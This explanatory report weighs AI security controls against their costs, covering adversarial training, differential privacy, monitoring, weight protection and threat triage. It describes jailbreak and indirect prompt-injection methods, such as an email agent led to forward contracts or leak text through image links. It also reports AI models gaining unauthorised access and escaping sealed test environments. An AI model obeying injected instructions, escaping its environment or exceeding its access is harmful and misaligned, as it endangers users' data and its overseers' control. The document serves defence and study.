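# Choosing AI security controls by cost and benefit, and when adversarial training is worth its expense

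## What are AI security controls, and how does adversarial training work?

An AI security control is any technical or organisational measure that lowers the chance of an attack on an AI system or the harm a successful attack does. Many of these controls are ordinary computer security, such as passwords, access rights and logs. Others exist because of how machine learning works. A training process adjusts a model's weights, often many millions of numbers, until the model's outputs fit a set of examples well. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so defenders can't check it line by line for flaws. An attacker can search for inputs on which the rule fails, or tamper with the training examples.

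Adversarial training is a control designed for manipulated inputs. The developer attacks the model throughout training and trains it to respond correctly to the attacked inputs too. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) count it among only three classes of defence against such inputs that have proved resilient, but they also call it expensive.

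### The main attacks

Evasion means changing an input so that a deployed model gives the wrong output. ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US state agencies used to verify people claiming unemployment benefits, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Researchers mostly study a subtler form of evasion, in which the attacker alters an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the model's output. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example.

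Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. Attackers once sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to make its spam filter learn to let later malicious mail through. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations there, and Microsoft took it down less than a day after launch. Both systems kept training on material that strangers supplied. Poisoning is much harder when outsiders can't add to the training data this way.

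In an extraction attack, the attacker steals a model or its training data by querying the model. An attacker may query a paid prediction service many times and use the answers to build a copy that works about as well. Researchers have also recovered further fragments of a copyrighted New York Times article by giving language models one sentence of it and letting them continue. Stealing a model is often a step towards another attack, because the thief can prepare evasion attacks on the copy in private.

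Prompt injection exploits the fact that language models receive instructions and data in one stream of text. If a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the page might contain a line telling the assistant to forward the user's private documents to a stranger. The model may obey that line because no separate channel marks it as data. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words a prompt to make the model produce something its developer has trained it to refuse, for instance by asking it to play a character who has no rules or by drawing a forbidden word with keyboard characters.

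### What the attacker knows

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Attackers can have three levels of knowledge about the model. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture without its weights, or the kind of data it trained on. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone white-box access.

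Attackers have to work harder when they don't know a model's internals, but not as much as defenders might hope. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a guide by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, puts black-box evasion at thousands of queries and white-box evasion at about a tenth of that. Vassilev and colleagues describe recent black-box methods that typically need fewer than 1,000. A transfer attack needs no queries to the target. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses full knowledge of that model to build the attack, and then tries it on the target, where it often works.

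An attacker may also know the defence and design an attack around it, which is called an adaptive attack. Published defences have a poor record against adaptive attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe an exercise in which researchers used them to get around all 13 defences they tested. A good score against off-the-shelf attacks is therefore weak evidence that a control will hold.

### Where controls act

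The expected loss from an attack is the probability that it succeeds in a given period multiplied by its cost if it does. For example, a fraud with a 5% chance of succeeding in a year and a cost of $2 million has an expected loss of $100,000 a year. A control can reduce either the probability or the cost.

Controls differ in the part of the system on which they act, and the part largely decides which attacks they can reach.

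| Where the control acts | Examples | Attacks it mainly addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Removing suspicious training examples; checking that downloaded data match the publisher's fingerprint | Poisoning |
| Training | Adversarial training; differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one record | Evasion; leaks of training data |
| Input and output checks | Filters that flag odd requests or harmful answers | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, some evasion |
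| System design and permissions | An assistant that can read email but cannot send it | Prompt injection |
| Access and infrastructure | Logins, rate limits, protected storage for weights | Extraction, black-box evasion, break-ins |
| Monitoring and human review | Logs, alerts, analysts who examine uncertain cases | Any attack that leaves a trace |

In the row on system design, designers assume that the model will produce malicious output whenever a malicious person has access to it, so they limit what that output can do. Vassilev and colleagues, who describe such designs, judged in 2025 that language models remained highly vulnerable to direct prompting attacks.

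How much a control helps depends on the threat model, as rate limits show. In an example from OWASP, an attack that needs 10,000 interactions takes about a week at one interaction a minute, which gives the defender time to notice it. The same limit does nothing against a transfer attack, and little against a prompt injection that works on the first try. Monitoring an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions by itself, also requires a way to stop it. OWASP advises that stopping methods, such as revoking the agent's credentials, isolating its session, or using a kill switch, should work whether or not the agent cooperates.

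### Adversarial training, step by step

The standard form of the method comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker alter each input first:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

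Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input from the data D, y for its correct label, L for the loss, and δ for the attacker's change, which must come from a set S of allowed changes. For images, S usually contains every change that alters no pixel by more than a limit ε. The goal is to find the weights with the smallest average loss when the attacker picks, for each input, the allowed change that produces the highest loss. Training performs the outer minimization, using an attack on the model for the inner maximization.

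If the loss were small for every allowed change, no allowed attack could succeed. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the developer approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). (The name is slightly misleading, because the attack climbs the loss.) PGD starts from a random point within ε of the original image. It computes the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening raises the loss. It then moves every pixel by a small amount α in the harmful direction, and wherever a pixel has strayed further than ε from its original value, it pulls the pixel back to the limit. That last operation is the projection, written Π:

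$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

After a fixed number of PGD steps, the developer adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on the attacked image, using its original, correct label. The developer then generates new attacks for the next batch of images using the updated weights. Each PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, which makes adversarial training expensive.

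A simple example with invented numbers shows one full round. The image has two pixels, each with brightness from 0 to 1. The model's score is 2 times the first pixel minus the second, and a positive score means "stop sign", the correct label. The loss is the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)). ε is 0.2, α is 0.08, and for simplicity the starting point is the image itself. Darkening the first pixel or brightening the second raises the loss.

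| Stage | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Score | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original image | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| After step 1 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| After step 2 | 0.34 | 0.76 | −0.08 | 0.73 |
| After step 3, with projection | 0.30 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

The second step already flips the answer. The third would have moved each pixel 0.24 from its starting value, so the projection limits the change to 0.20. With a learning rate of 1, one step of gradient descent on the attacked image then changes the weights from 2 and −1 to about 2.16 and −0.56. The attacked image now scores 0.20, on the correct side, and no new attack within the same limit can push the score lower. If the developer had trained on the original image instead, the same attack would have lowered the score to 0.05.

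In this toy example the harmful direction never changes, so a single large step would have worked as well. In a deep network the direction changes as the image changes, so PGD takes several small steps. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε set to 8, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

There is good evidence, though no proof, that PGD comes close to the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better, but concede that isolated points with higher loss may exist. The weight update is also supported by experiments rather than proof. Danskin's theorem justifies training on the worst-case input when the loss is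 smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a specified attack. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) compared two CIFAR-10 models on both measures, using a 20-step PGD attack. The ordinarily trained model had 95.01% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy, while the adversarially trained model had 87.25% and 45.84%.

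Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve their goal. Out of every 10,000 images, the adversarially trained model gets 8,725 right without an attack and 4,584 right under attack. If the attacker targets only images that the model would otherwise get right, and never corrects a mistake by accident, he succeeds on 4,141 of 8,725, or 47%. Against the ordinary model, he succeeds every time. Counting every wrong answer under attack as a success, out of all 10,000 images, would give a rate of 54% for the adversarially trained model, but that includes images it gets wrong even without an attack.

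A robust accuracy figure means little without the name of the attack used to measure it. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 45.8% under the 20-step attack, 56.1% under a one-step attack, and 64.2% under a seven-step attack transferred from a separately trained copy of the model.

### What adversarial training does not address

Someone who logs in with an administrator's stolen password can read the training data or replace the model, however robust its weights are. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the hosting platform to traditional cybersecurity. OWASP lists phishing and hijacked sessions among the risks that remain after an organisation has put access controls in place.

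Adversarial training does not filter out poisoned data. Its objective treats each label y as correct and lets the attacker change only the input. If an attacker has added a wrongly labelled example to the training data, adversarial training pushes the model towards the wrong label for both that example and nearby altered versions of it.

Adversarial training can fail against attacks unlike those used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks with a large ε, the networks fitted the narrow set of examples that this attack produces and showed no resistance to PGD. Their model for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, held up well against attacks at the ε of 0.3 used in training, but its accuracy fell sharply just beyond that. Real attackers have no reason to stay within such a limit. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing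 web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without optimising the changes, and a crop or a mask can easily change a pixel's value by far more than 8 steps out of 255.

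## Why are security controls for AI systems expensive?

An organisation's security budget reflects only some of the drawbacks of an AI security control. Adversarial training, for example, takes extra chip time and also makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, a loss that no supplier bills for.

| Kind of cost | What the organisation gives up | When it pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training computation | Extra chip time to train a protected model | With every newly trained version |
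| Computation and delay in use | Processing and waiting time | On every request, harmless or not |
| Lost accuracy and wrong refusals | Correct answers and honest customers' requests | As long as the control is in place |
| Specialist labour | Time of people who build, test and watch the control | Continuously |
| Postponed product work | Features and models that arrive later | While staff work on security instead |
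| Infrastructure | Secure buildings, networks and chips | Mostly before the system runs |

### Training computation and lost accuracy

Google's VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, is a good case for measuring both. Google trained it with differential privacy, which protects against leaks of training data by limiting how much any single record can affect the finished model.

Suppose a developer could train twice, once on a dataset D and once on D′, which lacks one record. Training involves chance, so either dataset could lead to many different models. Differential privacy requires that, for every set O of possible models,

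$$\Pr[M(D)\in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O] + \delta$$

and that the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. M is the training procedure, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. (This ε has nothing to do with the limit on pixel changes in adversarial training. The two fields happen to use the same letter.) At VaultGemma's ε of 2, adding a record can make an outcome at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely, so an attacker who studies the model can learn only a limited amount about whether a given record was in the data.

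Developers get this guarantee by adding noise during training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights using one gradient for a whole batch of examples. In private training, the developer computes a separate gradient for each example and shortens any that is longer than a limit C, which limits how much any one example can affect the weights. The developer then adds enough random noise to the sum of the gradients to hide each example's contribution.

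Generating the noise takes little computation, but keeping it small relative to the sum of the examples' gradients requires very large batches, which are expensive to process. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports noise with a standard deviation of about 0.61 C on each weight, where C is the maximum length of one example's gradient. Over a billion weights, this gives a noise vector about 19,400 C long. With 5,000 examples in a batch, the sum of the gradients could be at most 5,000 C long, much shorter than the noise. Google used about 518,000 examples per batch, which reduces the noise to about 4% of the longest possible sum.

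Training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips. With batches of that size, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), four times the size of the whole dataset. Google had earlier used the same dataset to train a model with 27 times as many weights. To make the large batches feasible, the developers also shortened each stretch of training text to 1,024 tokens.

Even so, VaultGemma answers far fewer questions correctly than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. Sinha and colleagues also compared VaultGemma with GPT-2, a somewhat larger OpenAI model from 2019.

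| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier, though their model does worse than that on HellaSwag. When they prompted it with 50-token openings from about a million training samples, it reproduced none of the continuations, even approximately, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some text. The privacy guarantee covers only a single 1,024-token sequence, and some documents appeared in the training data up to seven times, each time counting as a separate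 record.

The largest loss in the table is on trivia, and later work suggests why. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check each claim against the real Wikipedia article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. An ordinary Gemma 2 model with twice as many weights as VaultGemma, trained on the same data mix, scored 50.3%, so a difference in data is unlikely to explain the gap. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training ended before these articles existed.

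Ramesh and colleagues then trained a small model on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, and varied how often each fact appeared. Without noise, the model learned facts that it saw once in each pass through the data. At an ε of 30 it needed 60 repetitions per pass, and at 13 or below it learned none of the facts. The noise that hides one person's medical record also hides a fact that only a few documents mention. For such facts, the private models spread their guesses over more words and often wrote something false rather than leaving the fact out.

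An organisation can miss this loss of accuracy if it judges models by perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts text. In a related experiment, Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) an existing model on new articles about AI. The privately trained versions often had better perplexity, even though they got more facts wrong. The share of correct claims rose from 32.9% to 37.7% without privacy, but only to 33.8% at an ε of 16. At an ε of 8 it was 31.6%, no better than before fine-tuning. The automatic checker used for these figures agreed only imperfectly with human judges, but the judges also found more errors in the private model's better articles.

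Loosening a privacy guarantee recovers accuracy. In *ScoreShield* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, privacy protection at an ε of 1 reduced one model's accuracy from 55.46% to 39.44%. At an ε of 100, accuracy was between 52% and 55%. But the formal guarantee weakens exponentially as ε rises, and e¹⁰⁰ has 44 digits, so that setting formally guarantees almost no privacy.

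### Costs at each use

Monitoring adds a cost every time someone uses the system. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, in an environment where internet access had been left open by mistake. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that Anthropic built in response. The classifier looks for attempts to break out of a test environment. If it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It has to check harmless actions as well to find these attempts.

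Anthropic doesn't give the added cost or delay, but a rough calculation shows how small amounts add up. RAND (2024), a US research institute, cited an estimate of less than $0.005 per thousand tokens for running a leading model. At $0.005, a service that handles a billion exchanges a year, each 2,000 tokens long, would spend $10 million a year running the model. A monitor that costs a tenth as much to run would add $1 million a year, even if nobody attacks.

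Some controls can delay work for much longer than a classifier does. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and automatically pause the work if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time. A false alarm could therefore stop legitimate work when the teams are too busy to resolve it in time.

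Filters that block malicious requests also block some legitimate ones. Anthropic's public models have classifiers that block requests such as writing malware, but the company gives some partners versions with weaker safeguards, partly so that they can do defensive security work. Because attacks are usually rare, even a small error rate can block many legitimate requests. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them malicious, and a filter blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 0.5% of the rest. Each day, it stops 90 attacks and blocks about 5,000 legitimate requests.

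### Specialist labour and postponed work

A 2020 study of 28 organisations in 11 industries found only six ready to assign staff to making their models robust. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) still cites that figure. However, the figure predates the spread of language-model products and is now mostly of historical interest.

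A larger survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), asked 271 practitioners how they use AI and compared their answers with the six attacks that researchers study most. All six could occur in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had information that real attackers seldom get. An organisation therefore needs staff who can judge which published attacks apply to its own system, as well as staff who can build the defences.

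Even a leading AI company can run short of reviewers. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises and is scored, faster than its staff could vet them. Automated checks flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case, and Anthropic later found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms. These checks mainly looked for tasks that reward a model for cheating, but any control that relies on people to judge alerts can face the same shortage of reviewers.

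In early April, before the July incidents, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen defences because it judged that the company's exposure was growing faster than its protection. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

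If the 150 engineers spent three months on this, the effort took 37.5 engineer-years. That would cost $15 million, assuming $400,000 a year per engineer, including overheads. This figure excludes the cost of delayed or cancelled customer features, which Anthropic does not estimate.

Anthropic also delayed model development. It froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, mostly to fix faulty tasks, and paused higher-risk training on unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents. At the end of August, some of those environments had still not been manually reviewed. The risk in this case came largely from Anthropic's own models, but several of the measures, such as blocking outbound network traffic by default, also make it harder for an outsider to steal data.

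### Protecting model weights

Training a leading model is expensive. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. But someone who steals a model's weights needs little more than chips to run it, and could also remove the safeguards that the developer trained into it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, although RAND had earlier counted at least one leak of a leading model.

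RAND defined five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer can keep out. At Security Level 1 (SL1) the attacker is an amateur, at SL3 a cybercrime syndicate or an insider, and at SL5 a leading state that has made stealing from the developer a top priority. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a non-profit effort to prepare the industry for SL5 called the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most leading AI developers were finishing SL2 or approaching SL3. She presented this as her own impression, since companies don't publish their levels.

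Cost estimates are rough. At the low end, the consultancy Guidepost Solutions quotes its own expert in *The Next AI Arms Race Is About Fortifying DataCenters* as saying that advanced security adds up to 5% to construction costs. He was talking mainly about physical threats such as drones, so the figure leaves out most of what SL5 involves. At the high end, Nevo, who led the RAND study, expects full-scale SL5 data centres to need "tens of billions in funding" in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He gives no breakdown, and the sum covers a government programme to build whole facilities, so it includes more than the extra cost of securing a data centre that a company would have built anyway.

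The top security level is expensive because of what it requires. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is designed for attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It calls for a network with no outside connection, radio-shielded racks, and two-person supervision in the most sensitive areas. It also calls for security features that current AI chips lack and that chip makers would need years to develop.

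One security measure caps how fast data can leave the inner zone that holds the weights. At an illustrative cap of 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need 116 days to copy a terabyte of weights. But the cap also slows the developer's own transfers. Staff would have to move larger amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres.

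Thiergart warned that limiting what each employee can see inside AI companies as strictly as US government programmes do would impose "prohibitive productivity costs" on developers.

Operators can avoid part of this expense by protecting less. The SL5 sites proposed in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) run finished models and do no training. RAND judges that proven technology is enough to build them today, if operators accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response, where those restrictions are easier to justify than in a consumer product.

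Security costs also depend on timing. The policy institute IAPS interviewed and consulted 21 experts and concluded in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that operators pay less to build security in from the start than to add it to a finished data centre. But waiting for secure designs is costly too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that opening a 100-megawatt US data centre a year late, for any reason, would cost more than $500 million over the centre's lifetime, or over $40 million per month of delay if spread evenly.

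### Why the costs recur

Engineers can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by rewriting the faulty lines and testing whatever depends on them. A model has no such lines, but the developer can train it further on corrected examples. This changes weights that the model also uses for other inputs. In the two-pixel example of adversarial training, a single step on one attacked image changed both weights, which changed the score of almost every other image. The developer therefore has to test the whole model again after a fix, for accuracy as well as security.

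Developers must repeat security work for each new model version. Raff and colleagues point out that a company that retrains its model every quarter must pay for robustness each time. At Anthropic, staff must re-certify each repaired training environment before anyone uses it again, and the company asks outside testers to verify a test environment's isolation before every evaluation. Developers also need to update their tests. In a later account of the July incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of behaviour this serious. It has since added tests for such behaviour, and it expects monitoring to become harder as models advance.

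Attackers also adapt. A defender usually has to put a control in place first, and the attacker can then try different methods until one works. In an early example, researchers got around all 13 defences they tested. In 2026, Thiergart and colleagues, who drew on security staff from several leading AI companies, judged that the best available methods for detecting malicious content were still "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". This was an expert judgement rather than a new measurement, but that summer OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, and Anthropic responded by reinforcing its own environments.

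Because of this record, Thiergart and colleagues don't rely on automated detection alone. They would keep all incoming data isolated until both software and a human reviewer had cleared it, which adds labour and delay to every delivery.

Testing a control with adaptive attacks takes skilled people, who have to repeat the tests after each significant change. A control that fails early also costs more per month of protection. Suppose a filter costs $120,000 to build and test. If it works for a year, it costs $10,000 per month. If attackers find a way around it after three months, it costs $40,000 per month, and the organisation has to pay for a replacement.

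## Which threats deserve money?

Most controls cost money for as long as they stay in place, so an organisation should first work out which attacks could harm its system. Many published attacks need access that outsiders don't have, or would gain the attacker nothing.

### Ruling threats out

The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* contains a decision tree for choosing which threats to address. For each threat, the organisation checks whether its system has the features that make the attack possible, and then whether a successful attack would do enough harm to matter. If either answer is no, the organisation can disregard the threat. A company needn't defend against attacks that reconstruct its training data, for example, if those data aren't sensitive.

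A hypothetical retailer uses two AI systems. The first is a demand forecaster that the retailer trains on its own sales records and runs on its own servers. It predicts how many units each shop will sell next week, and planners use the predictions to place orders. The second is an email agent for staff, built on a supplier's language model. It reads messages from anyone, searches the employee's mailbox and shared documents, and sends replies without the employee's approval.

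| OWASP's question | Demand forecaster | Email agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the model generative? | No | Yes, and strangers' emails enter its prompt |
| Who trains it? | The retailer | The supplier |
| Who runs it? | The retailer | The supplier |
| Does the system add stored data to the model's input? | No | Yes: old emails, documents, standing instructions |
| Does the model classify things, such as spam or fraud? | No, it predicts quantities | No |
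| Can its output trigger actions? | No, planners place the orders | Yes, it sends email |
| Does the retailer train it on sensitive data? | Yes, on sales records | No, the retailer trains nothing |
| Is it the retailer's valuable property? | Hardly | No, it belongs to the supplier |
| Is the input sensitive? | Yes | Yes, and it leaves the retailer's network |
| Does the model write text? | No | Yes |

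Prompt injection isn't a threat to the forecaster, because the model doesn't follow written instructions. Outsiders can't send it queries or see its forecasts, so they can't use queries to copy the model or recover training records. The remaining threats are theft of the records and tampering with the records or the model, both of which require an insider or a break-in. The retailer should therefore spend on access rights, backups and logs, which its other databases need anyway.

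OWASP raises evasion only for models that classify, which is a simplification, because forecasting models can be evaded too. A manufacturer that wants the retailer to buy more stock might place large orders in the online shop and cancel them once the forecast has run. This would change the model's input without breaking into any system. But a simple rule, such as counting only paid orders, would stop most of it.

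The email agent's main problem is indirect prompt injection, where malicious instructions arrive in material the model reads rather than from the user. Anyone who knows an employee's address can send the agent such material. The OWASP AI Exchange warns of a combination called the lethal trifecta: an attacker can get text into the model's input, the model can reach sensitive data, and it can send data out. The retailer's agent meets all three conditions, so a stranger's email could tell it to find the latest supplier contract and forward it.

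The result changes if one of the three is missing. If a company worries only about leaks and its system has no way to send data to an attacker, OWASP advises that the risk needs no treatment. However, it's easy to overlook a way of sending data. The agent might write a summary that includes a link to an image on the attacker's server, with the stolen text in the web address. When the employee's screen loads the image, the text reaches the attacker, although the agent sent no email. An agent that can't send anything could still do other harm, such as by falsely telling an employee that a supplier has new bank details.

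Other threats to the agent are the supplier's job, because the retailer can't inspect the model's training data or guard the servers it runs on. The retailer can only choose a supplier carefully and ask for evidence of its security, and OWASP notes that suppliers usually disclose little about this. Model theft isn't a threat to the retailer because it has no model to lose. Direct prompt injection by employees is a minor threat if the agent has only the permissions of the person using it, since an employee who tricks it gains little that he couldn't already get.

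Two threats stay on the list for every system: ordinary software attacks, and overuse that makes the system slow or expensive. Overuse hardly matters for the forecaster. But someone could send the agent thousands of long emails, and the retailer would have to pay to process them.

The organisation then has to judge how likely each remaining attack is, which depends partly on motive. OWASP uses the example of a model that diagnoses skin diseases from photographs. Patients normally want a correct diagnosis, so they have no reason to fool it. A patient who could claim compensation from a restaurant by faking a reaction to its food does have a reason, so an insurer using the model can need protection that a clinic does not.

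OWASP then links each remaining threat to suitable controls in a large table. NIST, the US standards institute, does this in two ways. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues groups attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and describes mitigations for each group and their known weaknesses. It doesn't weigh those mitigations against a particular company's losses, so a company can't decide what to buy from the taxonomy alone. In August 2025, NIST also proposed a series of "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls for predictive models, language-model assistants, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. Under that scheme, the forecaster and the email agent would start from different lists of controls.

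### What real attackers do

Researchers have published thousands of attacks on machine-learning models, many of which use gradients, as PGD does. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that criminals mostly use much simpler methods. Several members of the team worked at companies that defend such systems, including Meta and Norton, which gave them evidence that academics rarely see.

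Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident caused by gradient-based adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot fake web pages. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, and experts had to check them by hand. Most of those pages looked unlike anything in the training data. The 100 evasive pages described earlier, with their cropped and blurred images, come from this study. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that people have known such tricks for decades.

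This evidence has a gap, though, because the researchers looked at pages that the detector couldn't classify with confidence. A very good gradient attack would make the detector classify a fake page as genuine with high confidence, so the page would never reach the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't prove such attacks don't happen, and write that real attackers may compute gradients after all. Their evidence is much stronger on which methods do work for attackers, and these are often cheap.

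Their account of Facebook's spam detection suggests why gradients may be of little use. The system has four layers, which mix machine learning with other methods. The upper layers block attacks at scale, including those that send many queries to learn how the system responds. Deep learning is most useful in the bottom layer, which few events reach. An attacker who can fool only the deep-learning model would still have to get past the layers above it. The system also delays its response, so a spammer may never learn which message gave him away or whether a model was involved.

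Researchers usually measure the effort behind a black-box attack by the number of queries, which leaves out people's time. In a 2021 contest in fooling phishing detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on what they knew about phishing pages rather than on an attack algorithm. A criminal who pays for people's time may well prefer the faster method, even though it takes nearly twice as many queries.

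Academic work rarely counts such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included human effort. The number of papers on an attack is therefore a poor guide to how much priority defenders should give it.

Later researchers still rely on this argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It adds that outsiders normally can't query these detectors, and that the measurements the detectors use depend on each other, so an attacker can't change one freely. Its source for the lack of real cases is Apruzzese and colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm that nothing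 has changed since.

An attacker can also search for a weakness without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps whichever works best and tries again. Gradients only make that search more efficient. A defender who expects no gradient attacks should still expect evasion, particularly where it is profitable, as in the attempts to get past ID.me's face checks.

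### What access outsiders have

Attackers are also limited by what companies let them reach. Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked the 271 practitioners mentioned earlier what outsiders could do with each system. They compared the answers with the assumptions in academic papers.

| Attack | Common assumption in research | What practitioners reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White-box evasion | The attacker has the model and can submit inputs | 4.1% of systems allow both |
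| Black-box evasion | The attacker can submit inputs, often 100 to 1,000 | 34.6% accept inputs without giving access to the model; 4.8% allow 100 to 1,000 queries |
| Poisoning | The attacker alters 10–30% of the training data | 6.6% make their training data publicly accessible |
| Model copying | The attacker submits chosen inputs and sees the outputs | 35.3% allow this |

Each of these attacks is possible against some systems, but white-box evasion is rare. About a third of the systems let outsiders send inputs and see outputs, while a quarter, including the forecaster, gave them no access.

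Query limits tend towards extremes. Of all respondents, 36.5% allowed no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, about 16% set no limit, and few chose anything in between. An attacker therefore gains little by reducing an attack from 1,000 queries to 100, since only another 4.8% of systems come within reach. Researchers have put much of their effort into that middle range.

The poisoning figures are harder to interpret, because an attacker may not need access to the company's own files. Among practitioners whose training data were closed to outsiders, 47.1% used no public data, but 10% took more than three-quarters of their data from public sources. An attacker could tamper with those sources before the company collects the data. Nearly half of all respondents also fine-tuned models made by somebody else, so they could end up with a poisoned model without using any poisoned data themselves.

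The survey probably describes the forecaster's situation better than the email agent's, because Grosse and colleagues left out people who only used products like ChatGPT and asked about permitted access rather than break-ins. In a conference talk, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security*, Grosse (2024) listed the reasons practitioners had given in another survey for calling evasion irrelevant. Some cited access controls, some cited the way they used the model, and others doubted that anyone would attack. A company can check its access controls, but its doubts about attackers are a guess unless it has looked for attacks.

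A company can't learn from public data how often to expect these attacks. Incident databases contain only what someone noticed and reported, and ID.me's count covers one service that guarded money. Raff and colleagues suggest that companies check a random sample of their own model's decisions by hand. If staff check 3,000 decisions and find no attack, the company can be 95% confident that the attack rate is below about 0.1%. With a million decisions a year, there could still be up to 1,000 attacks. The estimate also assumes that staff would recognise an attack.

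### A grid of nine threats

Raff and colleagues turned these considerations into a grid, with one of four verdicts for each combination of three attack types and three levels of attacker knowledge. The words in brackets are their ratings of how common such attacks are. "Extraction" covers both stealing a model and recovering its training data.

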